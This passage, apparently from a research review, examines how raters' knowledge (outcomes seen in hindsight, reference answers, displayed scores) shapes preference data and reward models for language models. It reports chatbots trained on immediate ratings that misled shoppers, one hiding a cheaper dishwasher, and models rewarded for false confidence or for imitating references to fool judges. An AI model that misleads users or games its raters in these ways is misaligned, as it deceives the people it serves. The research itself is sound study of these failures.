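Liang and colleagues then had 200 participants, recruited through the research platform Prolific, test two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given with hindsight. Each person used one version in one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants chose from fixed actions, such as asking about the required feature or the price, and received replies that the models had generated in advance. After deciding whether to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5.

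Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

| Chatbot | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Trained with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

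Before participants learned the outcome, they rated the two chatbots almost equally. After they learned it, the ratings differed by more than one point on a five-point scale. A developer who had only the first ratings would have had little reason to choose the chatbot that served customers better. The first ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot (p = 0.0005) but not for the conventionally trained one (p = 0.47).

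This is good evidence that information about outcomes can correct ratings of misleading advice. It is weaker evidence that human ratings given with hindsight would train a better model, because the participants tested finished models and a language model supplied all the training ratings. Liang and colleagues compared the rating model with people. In ten training scenarios, 30 people each chose between two shops, and the model's choice matched the majority every time. It also matched 95% of people's actions, such as buying or leaving. Ten matches out of ten are statistically compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%. The check apparently did not cover the ratings given with hindsight, since its description doesn't mention outcomes.

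Participants who didn't buy anything received no new information before their second rating. If a chatbot had wrongly discouraged them from buying a suitable product, they never found out, so their second rating could not reflect the mistake. The averages in the table combine these participants with buyers, which probably makes the effect of disclosure look smaller than it was for participants who did receive new information.

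Buyers learned only about the product they had bought, so they could still be misled about the alternatives. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot described a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model had the same racks. The $950 model did have adjustable racks, so learning the outcome would not have revealed the cheaper option. The researchers acknowledge that such limited hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to hide or misstate prices. When they gave the simulated rater full information about the options, its ratings came closer to true utility.

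Another problem is that everyone rated first without the outcome and then with it, so the researchers could not compare people who saw the outcome before rating with people who had already committed to an opinion. Being asked again right after bad news may also have suggested to participants that they should lower their rating. Repetition alone probably did not cause the drop, since the other chatbot's average hardly changed under the same procedure. But most of its users had no bad news to react to, so that comparison cannot rule out that people lowered their ratings because they thought they were expected to.

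There is also a little evidence from ordinary chatbot use. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation and then asks again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation arriving after a conversation about holiday destinations. In a two-week trial, eight people rated 71 conversations a second time. Their trust in the answers changed (p = 0.045), mostly downward, and they attributed this to checking other sources or looking at their options again. The trial was tiny, a booking does not prove that the person followed the chatbot's advice, and the study did not train a model on these ratings.

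### Showing raters the score

People can also receive missing information while they choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a delivery van moves across a grid. Each move on ordinary road loses one point, hitting a sheep loses 50, collecting a coin earns one and reaching the destination earns 50. Participants learned these rules and then compared pairs of short paths, most of which ended before the van reached its destination.

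Raters can sensibly judge an unfinished path in two ways. One is by partial return, which is the score so far. The other is by regret, which is how much the path has reduced the best final score the van could still reach. The researchers described regret to participants as "opportunity cost". The two measures can rank paths differently, because a van that makes a detour for coins may have the higher score so far even though it has moved away from its destination.

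In the "privileged" experiment, 39 people saw each path's score so far, and 43 saw its opportunity cost and the two figures used to calculate it. A control group of 42 saw only the paths. Everyone answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", and nobody told them to use the numbers.

The displays had a large effect. The control group's choices agreed with the score so far 48.6% of the time, compared with 75.3% in the group that saw that score. For opportunity cost, the corresponding figures were 55.9% and 75.8%. All three groups had seen both numbers while practicing the game, and the researchers removed anyone who failed a test of the rules, so the displays probably did more than teach people how the game worked. The number of people removed is unknown because of a data-management error.

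Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then fitted reward functions to the choices, calculated the best way to play under each one, and counted how often that play was near-optimal under the true rules. Choices made with the score displayed led to near-optimal play more often than the control group's choices, except with the largest training sets, where the two were equal. Displaying the opportunity cost gave similar results. In each case, the fitting method assumed that people were judging by the displayed quantity, so part of the benefit came from making the ratings match that assumption.

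The experiment is a demonstration rather than a practical technique, because it displayed numbers calculated from the true reward, which developers do not have. If they had it, they could train on it and skip the ratings.

The experiment is still relevant to language models because the two displays shifted similar people's judgments in different directions. Extra information can fill a gap in a rater's knowledge, but it can also influence what the rater thinks they should judge. A rater who sees a reference answer next to a response might similarly take "better" to mean "closer to this answer".

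A follow-up also found that more consistent ratings do not guarantee a better reward. The researchers taught ten people to calculate the score so far and judge by it. Their choices agreed with that score 75.5% of the time, compared with 53.7% for an untrained group, but the rewards fitted to their choices often led to poor play. The dataset had too few pairs in which one path reached the destination early, and without such pairs the true reward is hard to infer with this method. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the results.

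### When a true outcome misleads

Rating by the score so far is like judging an outcome, while rating by opportunity cost is like judging a decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is a poor decision either way. A rater with hindsight knows whether the ticket won, and this knowledge can make the reward worse.

Suppose a model can give one of two pieces of advice. Option A gives the user 0.2 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Option B always gives 0. The average result of A is

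0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.28

so the model should recommend B. Now suppose that each rater sees one randomly drawn outcome of A next to B's outcome of 0, and prefers whichever is higher. Sixty percent see a gain and prefer A, while 40% see a loss and prefer B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

A policy that maximizes this reward alone will always recommend A. Even with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, at a weight of 0.1, the optimal policy recommends A about 58 times as often as B if the starting model recommends both equally often. Training lowers the user's average result from −0.14 to about −0.28.

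Every rater in this example knows what happened and makes a reasonable choice between the two outcomes. The failure occurs because a comparison records which outcome was better but not by how much, so a loss of 1 counts no more than a gain of 0.2. More raters would not help, because they would only measure the 60% more precisely. Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result, would lead people to make the same choices, but the failure does not require it. A blind rater who knew A's odds and payoffs could work out that B was better.

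The example depends on people reacting reliably to small gains. If raters who saw the gain of 0.2 chose A fewer than five times in six, and those who saw the loss always chose B, B would win overall. Real raters may well be nearly indifferent to a small gain and strongly opposed to a large loss, in which case their uncertainty would restore some of the missing information to the data.

Theoretical work suggests that the problem is general. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when some of the information that affects people's choices is missing from the data, standard preference learning ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. Because this rule rewards an option for how often it beats the others, it tends to give too little weight to very good and very bad results. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that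 even unlimited, error-free comparisons can lead to a model far worse than the best one available. In this analysis, the model cannot always identify in advance which strategy suits a question, and the possible shortfall grows with the number of strategies it could use.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports a similar failure in a simulated version of the delivery game where some squares led to a win or a loss with equal probability. The simulation used artificial preferences and four combinations of winning and losing rewards. When the preferences followed the rewards collected on each path, learning reached near-optimal play in all ten test games for three of the combinations, but in none for the fourth. It reached near-optimal play in all ten games for all four combinations when the preferences followed the quality of the decisions.

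Luck was less of a problem in the shopping study because the product data largely determined whether a purchase was suitable. When a customer discovered that a television lacked a promised feature, the outcome showed that a claim was false. In investment or medicine, a bad result may not show that the advice was wrong. Liang and colleagues define hindsight value as an average over possible outcomes, but comparing one simulated outcome of each response does not measure that average.

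Numerical scores avoid this problem. If raters scored A's outcomes at exactly 0.2 and −1, the average over many ratings would approach −0.28 and B would win. Zhao and colleagues also recommend human scoring instead of comparisons for such tasks. But raters would have to use the scale consistently. If they gave a serious loss 2 out of 5, no change 3, and a small gain 4, A would average 3.2 and still beat B.

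Asking raters to judge the decision instead of the result is simpler, but it did not help in the one small test available. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave the delivery game tunnels that sent the van to a random location, and asked ten people "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Their choices agreed with the researchers' measure of decision quality 61.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% for ten people asked which path they preferred. The difference was not statistically significant.

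Raters may also need to know how capable the trained model will be. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who sees the car complete the cliff road may prefer that route, but a car that learns to imitate the drive and does so imperfectly could go over the edge. In an experiment, the researchers changed participants' preferences by changing their beliefs about the system's abilities.

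A simulator could show raters many possible outcomes of the same advice, so that they judge the whole range instead of one lucky or unlucky case. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) explores such comparisons for robots that move among people, where collisions are rare but serious. People may be cautious and give these risks more weight than a simple average would. If a learning method ignores this caution, the learned reward can overstate how bad raters think a collision is. The researchers' method accounts for it and can improve the learned reward, but they have tested it only with simulated users.

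## Does seeing the correct answer first distort a rater's judgment?

The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment corrected their far too generous ratings when they learned how their purchases had turned out. But people who know the correct answer can no longer judge a response as someone who doesn't know it would, even if they try. Psychologists have documented this effect since the 1970s, mostly in judgments of how likely or difficult something was. The closest evidence about language technology comes from machine translation, where two research teams analyzed the same ratings and reached opposite conclusions.

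### Judging with the answer in mind

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see something as more obvious or foreseeable after learning the answer. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Readers who did not know how the war ended put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, compared with 57% among readers who were told that the British won. Fischhoff told other groups different endings, and each group considered the ending it had heard more likely than uninformed readers did. The bias persisted when he asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending.

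Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, describe two common ways to measure this bias. In the first, researchers ask people to guess, tell them the answer and then ask them to recall their guess. Someone who guessed that a piano has 50 keys may, after learning that it has 88, remember having said 80. In the second, researchers give the answer first and ask people what they would have guessed without it, or what an uninformed person would guess. These estimates are also too close to the correct answer. A rater who reads the reference answer and then tries to judge a response fairly faces much the same task.

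Warning people about hindsight bias and asking them to avoid it does not remove it, but telling them that the answer they received was wrong does. The bias can also reverse when the answer is surprising. In one experiment that Bernstein and colleagues review, participants read about a fictional battle between the Hutu and the Tutsi. Those who learned that the Tutsi had won, although the Hutu had the better-disciplined troops, thought an uninformed person would have expected the Hutu to win.

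Participants in these experiments did not rate chatbot responses, so applying the findings to preference ratings is an inference. A rater who has just read "Jupiter" on a note may think the question about the shortest day is easier than it is, and that the response answering "Mercury" was careless. The same rater may find a one-word "Jupiter" sufficient because they no longer need an explanation. But the correct answer could also surprise them, since Mercury's fast orbit seems to suggest a short day, and they might then judge the mistake more leniently. If the direction of the bias varies between questions, developers could not remove it by applying a single correction to all ratings made after seeing the answer.

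In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five studies of outcome bias in which students judged other people's medical or gambling decisions. In one case, a physician went ahead with heart surgery that kills 8% of patients. Students judged this decision more favorably when the patient survived than when he died, although they knew everything the physician had known at the time. The students who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such judgments, even though outcomes had affected their own.

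By analogy, raters who know the reference answer might give too much credit to the reasoning in a correct response and too little to the reasoning in a wrong one. When a developer wants to reward correct answers, part of this bias is harmless, because the correct response should win anyway. The bias does harm when raters are supposed to judge the reasoning separately, or when both responses are wrong but one is a sensible attempt.

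In 1996, Colleen Kelley and Larry Jacoby asked participants how hard other people would find an anagram such as FSCAR, which rearranges to "scarf". Participants who had to solve the anagram could judge by their own effort. Those who saw the solution next to it lacked that cue, and they predicted other people's performance less accurately. A rater who can see the reference answer may likewise lose their sense of how hard a question is, and with it their basis for deciding whether a hedge was appropriate.

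### Careful thought and a known track record

Raters often see a response's reasoning as well as its answer, and people value signs of careful thought even when they know how accurate the thinker is. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, De Neys and Raoelison (2025) asked people to rate imaginary reasoners who tackled complex problems either quickly, by intuition, or slowly, by deliberation. Some descriptions said the reasoner was usually right or usually wrong, while others didn't mention accuracy. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how good and how smart each reasoner was, and how far they would follow that person's advice.

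The 239 participants in the first study strongly preferred accurate reasoners to inaccurate ones. But they also rated deliberation above intuition at every level of accuracy, including when both reasoners were usually wrong. The preference for deliberation was strongest when participants knew nothing about accuracy. The same pattern appeared when the descriptions gave exact scores of 95% or 5%, when participants had only about six seconds to respond, and among participants in France and India.

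In the second study, participants could win £1 by picking the person who would solve a problem correctly. About 77% bet on the accurate deliberator and 22% on the accurate intuitive reasoner, although both were described as equally accurate.

In preference ratings, disclosing the correct answer would therefore probably reduce the reward for visible deliberation without eliminating it. As an invented example, suppose two responses give the same correct answer, but one adds a long, unhelpful chain of reasoning. If 70% of blind raters prefer the longer response, its Bradley-Terry score is 0.85 higher. If only 60% prefer it after seeing the reference answer, its lead falls to 0.41, so disclosure would correct part of the blind raters' bias.

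Raters who see the correct answer may also start to treat necessary reasoning as padding if the answer makes a hard question feel easy. De Neys and Raoelison note that people are unlikely to admire someone who deliberates over 5 + 5, because needing to think about an easy problem can look like a weakness. The studies did not test whether seeing the answer has this effect on raters. Participants learned about a person's past record, not whether a particular answer was right, and they read descriptions of reasoning instead of the reasoning itself.

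### A dispute over translations

Researchers evaluating machine translation have long given raters a professional translation, called a reference, to compare with the machine's. This lets someone who reads only English judge a translation from Chinese. But it can cause reference bias, which means favoring responses that resemble the reference over equally good ones that do not. A sentence usually has several good translations, and a rater may mark down one that differs from the reference.

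To test this, Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, used 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences, each of which also had four professional translations. They divided 20 native English speakers, all translators or language researchers, into four groups of five. Every group rated the same machine translations, but each saw a different set of professional translations as references. Raters scored how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Another five people, who knew both languages, judged the machine translations against the Chinese source.

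Fomicheva and Specia reasoned that if references did not influence raters, two people with different references should agree as often as two people with the same one. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.197 for people with the same reference, 0.163 for people with different references, and 0.190 for the bilingual raters. All three values are low, but they reported that the difference between the first two was statistically significant and concluded that the reference strongly biases raters.

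The groups also gave different average scores. The table compares these scores with BLEU, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases the machine translations share with the reference.

| Reference shown | Average human score (1 to 5) | BLEU (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference 1 | 1.98 | 0.165 |
| Reference 2 | 2.34 | 0.137 |
| Reference 3 | 2.56 | 0.168 |
| Reference 4 | 2.74 | 0.106 |

A preference for familiar wording cannot explain these averages by itself, because the raters who saw reference 4 gave the highest scores even though the machine translations had the least in common with it.

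Wording does seem to matter in one example the researchers discuss. The machine translation was "But all this is beyond the control of you", and reference 1 was almost identical. The raters who saw reference 1 gave this sentence an average of 3.4, although they were the harshest group overall. The groups who saw looser translations, such as "But you can't choose that", gave it between 2.0 and 2.8. But those raters may simply have followed their instructions. They were asked how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation captured, and being unable to choose something is not quite the same as having no control over it.

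Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reanalyzed the data and found several statistical errors. The original confidence intervals were too narrow, and the resampling behind them drew samples of the wrong size, in the wrong way and too few times. Once the width was corrected, the intervals for same-reference and different-reference pairs overlapped, and they still overlapped after the other corrections. The reported evidence that references affected agreement therefore no longer held.

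Ma and colleagues also argue that ordinary differences between raters could account for part or all of the gap between the groups' average scores. The highest and lowest group averages differed by 0.76 points, but individual raters given the same reference differed by up to 0.97.

This argument is less convincing, because it compares averages of five people with individuals. Averages vary less, since strict and lenient raters partly cancel out. Within each of the four groups, the strictest and most lenient raters' average scores differed by 0.55 to 0.97 points. A rough calculation from these differences suggests that if the reference made no difference and raters had been assigned at random, the group averages would typically spread over about 0.3 points, much less than the observed 0.76. Fomicheva and Specia do not state that they assigned raters at random, so one group may just have been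 stricter. Still, the averages provide some evidence that the reference affected scores.

The reanalysis alone could not establish that reference bias is small, because overlapping intervals from 20 people do not rule out a real effect. Ma and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment in which professional translators corrected each machine translation using the source text, without seeing the existing reference. Crowdworkers then rated the machine translation against this corrected version and, in a separate run, against an ordinary reference. The corrected version changes only what the translator considered wrong, so a good translation should rarely lose points for unusual wording. If ordinary references cause bias, some translations should score well against the corrected version and poorly against the ordinary reference.

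The crowdworkers evidently compared meaning and not just words. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for the 100 translations from Chinese and at 0.854 for 70 translations from English into Spanish. BLEU, which depends heavily on shared wording, correlated with the scores against corrected versions at only 0.399 and 0.588.

Two translations stood out because they scored well against the corrected version but poorly against the reference. In the Chinese set, the reference contained a mistake. In the Spanish set, the source was "A straightforward man", which the machine translated as *un hombre sencillo* (a simple man) and the reference as *un hombre sincero* (a sincere man). Ma and colleagues consider both translations correct, but their meanings differ, so raters who compared them gave the machine translation a lower score.

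Ma and colleagues' case against a strong bias toward similar wording is more convincing, because their experiment separated translation quality from resemblance to the reference, which the original study could not do. Their experiment does not rule out a smaller bias. They averaged at least 15 ratings for each translation and standardized the scores, so a reference that made everyone stricter by the same amount would not have changed the correlation. Fomicheva and Specia's broader point that one reference is an imperfect substitute for the source still holds, and the two outliers illustrate it.

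The form of the reference seems likely to affect preference ratings. A note containing only "Jupiter" gives raters little reason to expect particular wording, while a full model response has a structure, a level of detail and a choice of examples that they could come to expect. Even a bias too small to notice in these correlations could matter once training amplifies it.

### Checking for errors before scoring

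Any task that raters do before giving an overall score may also influence it. In an appendix, Hosking and colleagues compare two groups of crowdworkers who rated the same responses. The first group gave only an overall score, while the second first checked each response for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and irrelevant material. For almost every kind of error, the marked errors correlated more strongly with the second group's overall scores than with the first group's. The researchers call this priming, meaning that the list of errors influenced what raters considered when scoring.

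But the correlation would probably be higher even if the checklist had no effect. The people who checked for errors supplied both the error marks and their own overall scores, whereas the comparison group's scores came from different people. Someone who dislikes a response may both mark more errors and give it a lower score.

The average scores are more informative. People who gave only an overall score rated the model Falcon 40B above MPT 30B, by 3.79 to 3.76. Those who had checked for errors rated MPT higher, by 3.77 to 3.66. They had marked 6.9% of Falcon's responses as irrelevant, compared with 2.2% of MPT's, and had marked Falcon's responses as misrepresenting the request more than twice as often. This is consistent with priming, but chance could also explain such a small reversal.

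The checklist did not include a correct answer, so the result is only indirect evidence about the effect of showing raters one. If the result does reflect priming, a reference answer might similarly lead raters to give more weight to correctness and less to clarity or tact. That would often be desirable, because Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers gave little weight to factual errors.

In the same data, crowdworkers marked factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written responses that the datasets supplied for these requests, a higher rate than for any of the four models. The people who had checked for errors also gave the human-written responses the lowest average score. Crowdworkers are unreliable judges of facts, but a developer who used these responses as references would be asking raters to judge model responses against texts that other raters considered worse.

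### Grading reasoning beside a solution

Reference answers are especially useful to people who grade mathematical reasoning. Comparing final answers does not check the reasoning, so some developers ask people to label individual steps and train a reward model on those labels.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues collected such labels at DeepMind for grade-school problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Annotators saw the problem, a full reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step counted as a mistake only if it contained incorrect information or if the model would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. The researchers accepted 21 of 91 candidates after a qualifying test and later discarded the work of four whose labels were inconsistent with other people's. The training set had 1,560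 solutions and 9,856 step labels.

Annotators could still find errors behind a correct answer. In one problem, a leaking boat takes on two liters of water for every ten feet its owner rows. The model correctly concluded that 16 liters had leaked in by the time the boat reached shore. But in one step it claimed that the boat took in 0.2 liters for every ten feet, and an annotator marked that step as wrong.

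But annotators agreed much less about solutions with correct final answers. On the training problems, which the researchers had chosen because the model usually got them wrong, annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. For solutions that ended in the correct answer, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning contained any mistake, but kappa was only 0.34. Annotators considered most of these solutions correct, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance.

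The annotators' disagreement affected how good the models appeared. For the model with the fewest flawed solutions, the share judged flawed was 6.8% if one annotator's objection was enough and 0% if both had to object.

Uesato and colleagues attribute the disagreement to mistakes tending to be subtler when the final answer is right. Outcome bias might also contribute if some annotators check less carefully once they see that the answer matches. The data cannot separate these explanations, because every annotator had the reference solution.

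What labelers saw is less clear for PRM800K, a set of 800,000 step labels for harder, competition-style problems that OpenAI released in 2023. Each record contains the correct answer and a worked solution, but labelers may not have seen them. The instructions for the second phase of labeling told labelers not to select steps with incorrect final answers, and to mark a final step as bad if the solution had skipped a case, even if the number was right. A labeler could follow both rules by looking at a displayed answer or by working through the problem, so the rules do not show whether the answer was displayed.

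If labelers did see the answer, hindsight could have affected some of their other judgments. The instructions asked them to give the top rating only to steps they could verify within about 30 seconds, and a step is easier to verify with the solution at hand. Labelers could also reward a sensible attempt that led nowhere, provided it was not "immediately obviously" a wrong direction. This rule protects against outcome bias, but applying it requires judging how obvious the failure was, and hindsight bias distorts that kind of judgment.

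Labelers could also have picked up a hint from the solutions they were given, even without seeing the correct answers. In the second phase, OpenAI selected solutions that its best reward model so far rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. These are useful for training because the reward model must have misjudged at least one step. But a labeler who sees many of them may learn to expect a mistake.

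Suppose two labelers notice something odd in a solution that is twice as likely to appear in a flawed solution as in a sound one. If the first believes that half of all solutions are flawed, they should now estimate a 67% chance that this one is. If the second believes that nine in ten are flawed, they should estimate 95%. The second labeler will probably look harder for a mistake and may object to an unclear step that the first would accept. Both are reasoning sensibly from what they believe, but a reward model would learn different standards from their labels.

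Some organizers warn graders that reference solutions can be wrong. *How to Use the Grading Tool*, a guide from the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT, is for people who grade mathematical proofs written by language models. It tells them to read the reference solution before the model's attempt, and the tool then shows the two side by side. The guide warns that the reference solutions may contain mistakes because a program extracted them, and it tells graders to accept any valid proof, however much it differs from the reference. Graders can report a faulty solution, and the report appears in a red box for anyone who opens the problem later.

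This warning might work better than a general reminder about bias, since hindsight bias disappears when people learn that the answer they were given was wrong. But most of the solutions are presumably right, and the warning gives graders little reason to disregard those. INSAIT does not report whether the warning changed any grades.

### When the judge is a model

Researchers have tested the effect of reference answers more directly on language models that act as judges than on people, because they can easily run the same model with and without a reference answer. People may react differently from models.

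In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six models as judges on pairs of responses in which one was better. Adding a reference answer raised all six models' accuracy, by 0.57 to 4.74 percentage points. The researchers then had another model rewrite the worse response in each pair to exploit the judge's reliance on the reference, while trying to preserve the response's meaning. On these altered pairs, adding a reference could lower accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 lost 1.66 points, though it had gained 4.74 on the original pairs.

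In further tests, judges favored responses that copied the reference's format or followed its method, even when the content was no better. In mathematics, Li and colleagues counted how often a judge that had correctly located an error failed to locate it after the solution was rewritten in this way. Formulaic phrases such as "therefore" and "let x be" seemed to make a solution look sounder. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more susceptible. The researchers designed the rewrites to mislead, so the results show how judges can fail, but not how often they would fail on ordinary responses.

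Judges can also ignore a reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with false ones and had 13 models judge whether a response matched the reference, which only requires comparing two answers. On science questions with randomly substituted answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It often rejected responses that matched the false reference, apparently because it relied on its own knowledge instead. When the substituted answer was one the judge already treated as correct, its accuracy hardly changed.

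Newer models lost much less accuracy. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points. A version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering lost 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the version that does not. Together with Li and colleagues' results, this suggests that reasoning models rely more on the reference, which makes them better at following it but perhaps easier to mislead with a response that imitates it.

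Lee and colleagues count it as a failure when a judge overrules the reference, because they are testing whether judges follow instructions. In training, overruling a wrong reference could be useful, since a human expert who noticed the error and preferred the correct response would produce a better rating than someone who trusted the reference.

Model judges also show at least one of the human tendencies described above. When De Neys and Raoelison gave their descriptions to ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, both models rated deliberation above intuition at every level of accuracy. Replacing people with models may therefore not remove this bias.

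### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see the correct answer before or after comparing two responses, then trained a reward model on each set of ratings. Without one, nobody can say how much showing raters the answer distorts the reward, or whether the distortion outweighs the benefit of catching more mistakes. The driving-game experiment has the most similar design, but it did not involve language models. The shopping experiment involved language models, but it did not vary when people learned the outcome or train a model on their ratings.

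Such an experiment would need to include pairs in which both responses are right or both are wrong. When only one is right, raters can use the reference answer to identify it, so their accuracy should improve. When both give the same answer, raters cannot use the reference answer to choose between them, so any change in their choices would have to come from how they judge the reasoning, explanation or tone. Experts could assess those qualities without time pressure to determine whether the change was an improvement.

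An overall accuracy figure could hide the problem. Suppose 60% of the pairs contain one right and one wrong response, and showing raters the correct answer raises the share of correct choices among these pairs from 70% to 95%. In the other 40%, suppose it lowers the share of raters who choose the better-reasoned response from 70% to 55%. Overall accuracy would still rise from 70% to 79%, even though the reward model would receive worse information about reasoning.

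## How does a rater's knowledge change the reward for expressing doubt?

A hedge is useful when it shows readers which answers to check. The phrase "I think", as in "I think it's Jupiter", does this if a model uses it mostly on questions it often gets wrong, but not if the model uses it everywhere or nowhere. Researchers use the term "calibration" for how well a model's expressed confidence matches how often it is right.

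Calibration is a property of many answers, but raters judge only one or two at a time, so they cannot see it and can only react to individual hedges. Hindsight bias may make the doubt in "I think it's Jupiter" look foolish to a rater who knows the answer, while a rater who doesn't know cannot tell whether the doubt was justified. Training combines many such reactions, which together determine when a model gets a higher reward for sounding sure.

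### When sounding sure pays

The derivation that follows is original rather than taken from a published study, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that raters' judgments give a confident right answer an average reward of a, a hedged right answer b, a hedged wrong answer c and a confident wrong answer d. If the model is right with probability p, it earns pa + (1 − p)d on average by sounding sure and pb + (1 − p)c by hedging. Sounding sure earns more when

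p(a − b) > (1 − p)(c − d)

The left side is what a hedge costs when the answer is right, and the right side is what it saves when the answer is wrong. If both differences are positive, the condition becomes

p > (c − d) / ((a − b) + (c − d))

| How raters react | a | b | c | d | Sounding sure pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | p is above 60% |
| Doubt about a right answer looks needless | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.4 | p is above 37.5% |
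| Confident mistakes look worse | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 | p is above 75% |
| Both of these | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −1 | p is above 54.5% |
| All wrong answers score alike | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | Always |
| Raters cannot tell right from wrong and dislike hedges | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | Always |

A rater's knowledge of the answer can therefore push a model toward either confidence or hedging. If that knowledge makes doubt look needless, a model that is right only 40% of the time earns more reward by sounding sure. But an informed rater can also recognize a confident wrong answer and mark it down heavily, which favors hedging. If the correct answer surprises raters, they may even rate a hedged right answer favorably. Raising b to 0.9 in the starting case moves the threshold to 86%.

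If a rater dislikes hedges and can't tell whether an answer is right, a hedge lowers the reward by 0.4 in either case. The choice that maximizes reward therefore doesn't depend on p, the probability that the answer is right, and even a model that is nearly always wrong earns more reward by sounding sure.

Most raters have some knowledge of the subject. Suppose they recognize every right answer but mistake a share f of wrong answers for right ones, hedged or not, and score them accordingly. In the starting case, hedging then raises the score of a wrong answer by 0.6 − f on average instead of 0.6, and the threshold becomes (0.6 − f)/(1 − f). A model therefore gains less from expressing doubt as it gets better at convincing its raters. The threshold falls to 20% when raters accept half of all wrong answers and reaches zero when they accept 60%. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, the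 false positive rate was 46.7% before training with the general reward and 70.2% afterward. With the invented scores, those rates would put the threshold at 25% before training and zero afterward.

The policy does not need to calculate p for any of this to happen, because training reinforces whichever wording earned more on similar questions.

### Do raters dislike doubt or the answers that contain it?

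The best-known evidence that preference ratings discourage hedging comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). They counted hedges and emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" in four preference datasets covering web-based question answering, summaries, instructions and conversations with an assistant. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

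Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and raters preferred plain texts to emphatic ones. A plain answer can still sound sure, though. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They chose to rely on answers with plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those with emphatic openings. They chose to look up about 90% of the answers that began with a hedge.

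Zhou and colleagues conclude that human raters are biased against uncertainty, but did not check which of the texts were correct. Hedged answers are often wrong. When the researchers asked nine language models to answer exam questions and express their certainty, emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%. Suppose raters compared a random answer from each group, always picked the right one if only one was right, and otherwise flipped a coin. They would choose the hedged answer only about 40% of the time, even though they ignored tone. The gap in the preference datasets is smaller, so it could have come from well-informed raters with no dislike of hedging or from uninformed raters who found hedged answers less impressive.

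The datasets do not help separate these explanations because they do not record what each rater knew. Someone who rates a summary can compare it with the original text, while someone who rates a chatbot's reply may have nothing to compare it with. Zhou and colleagues combined the datasets in their main figures. One of the four datasets has "synthetic" in its name, so some of its labels may not reflect human judgments.

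A small test in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of a hedge on informed raters. Nine people judged whether answers to trivia-style questions were correct, with the reference answer in front of them. Three saw 100 answers in plain wording, three saw the same answers with emphatic phrases, and three saw them with hedges. The groups were right 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% of the time, respectively. Most answers in the dataset were correct, so accuracy would have dropped noticeably if hedges had made people reject many more of them.

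This suggests that people who know the answer can ignore a hedge when they judge only correctness. It is weaker evidence about preference ratings, where the rater decides which response is better overall and may reasonably care about tone. Raters who have the reference answer could accept "I think it's Jupiter" as correct and still prefer "It's Jupiter".

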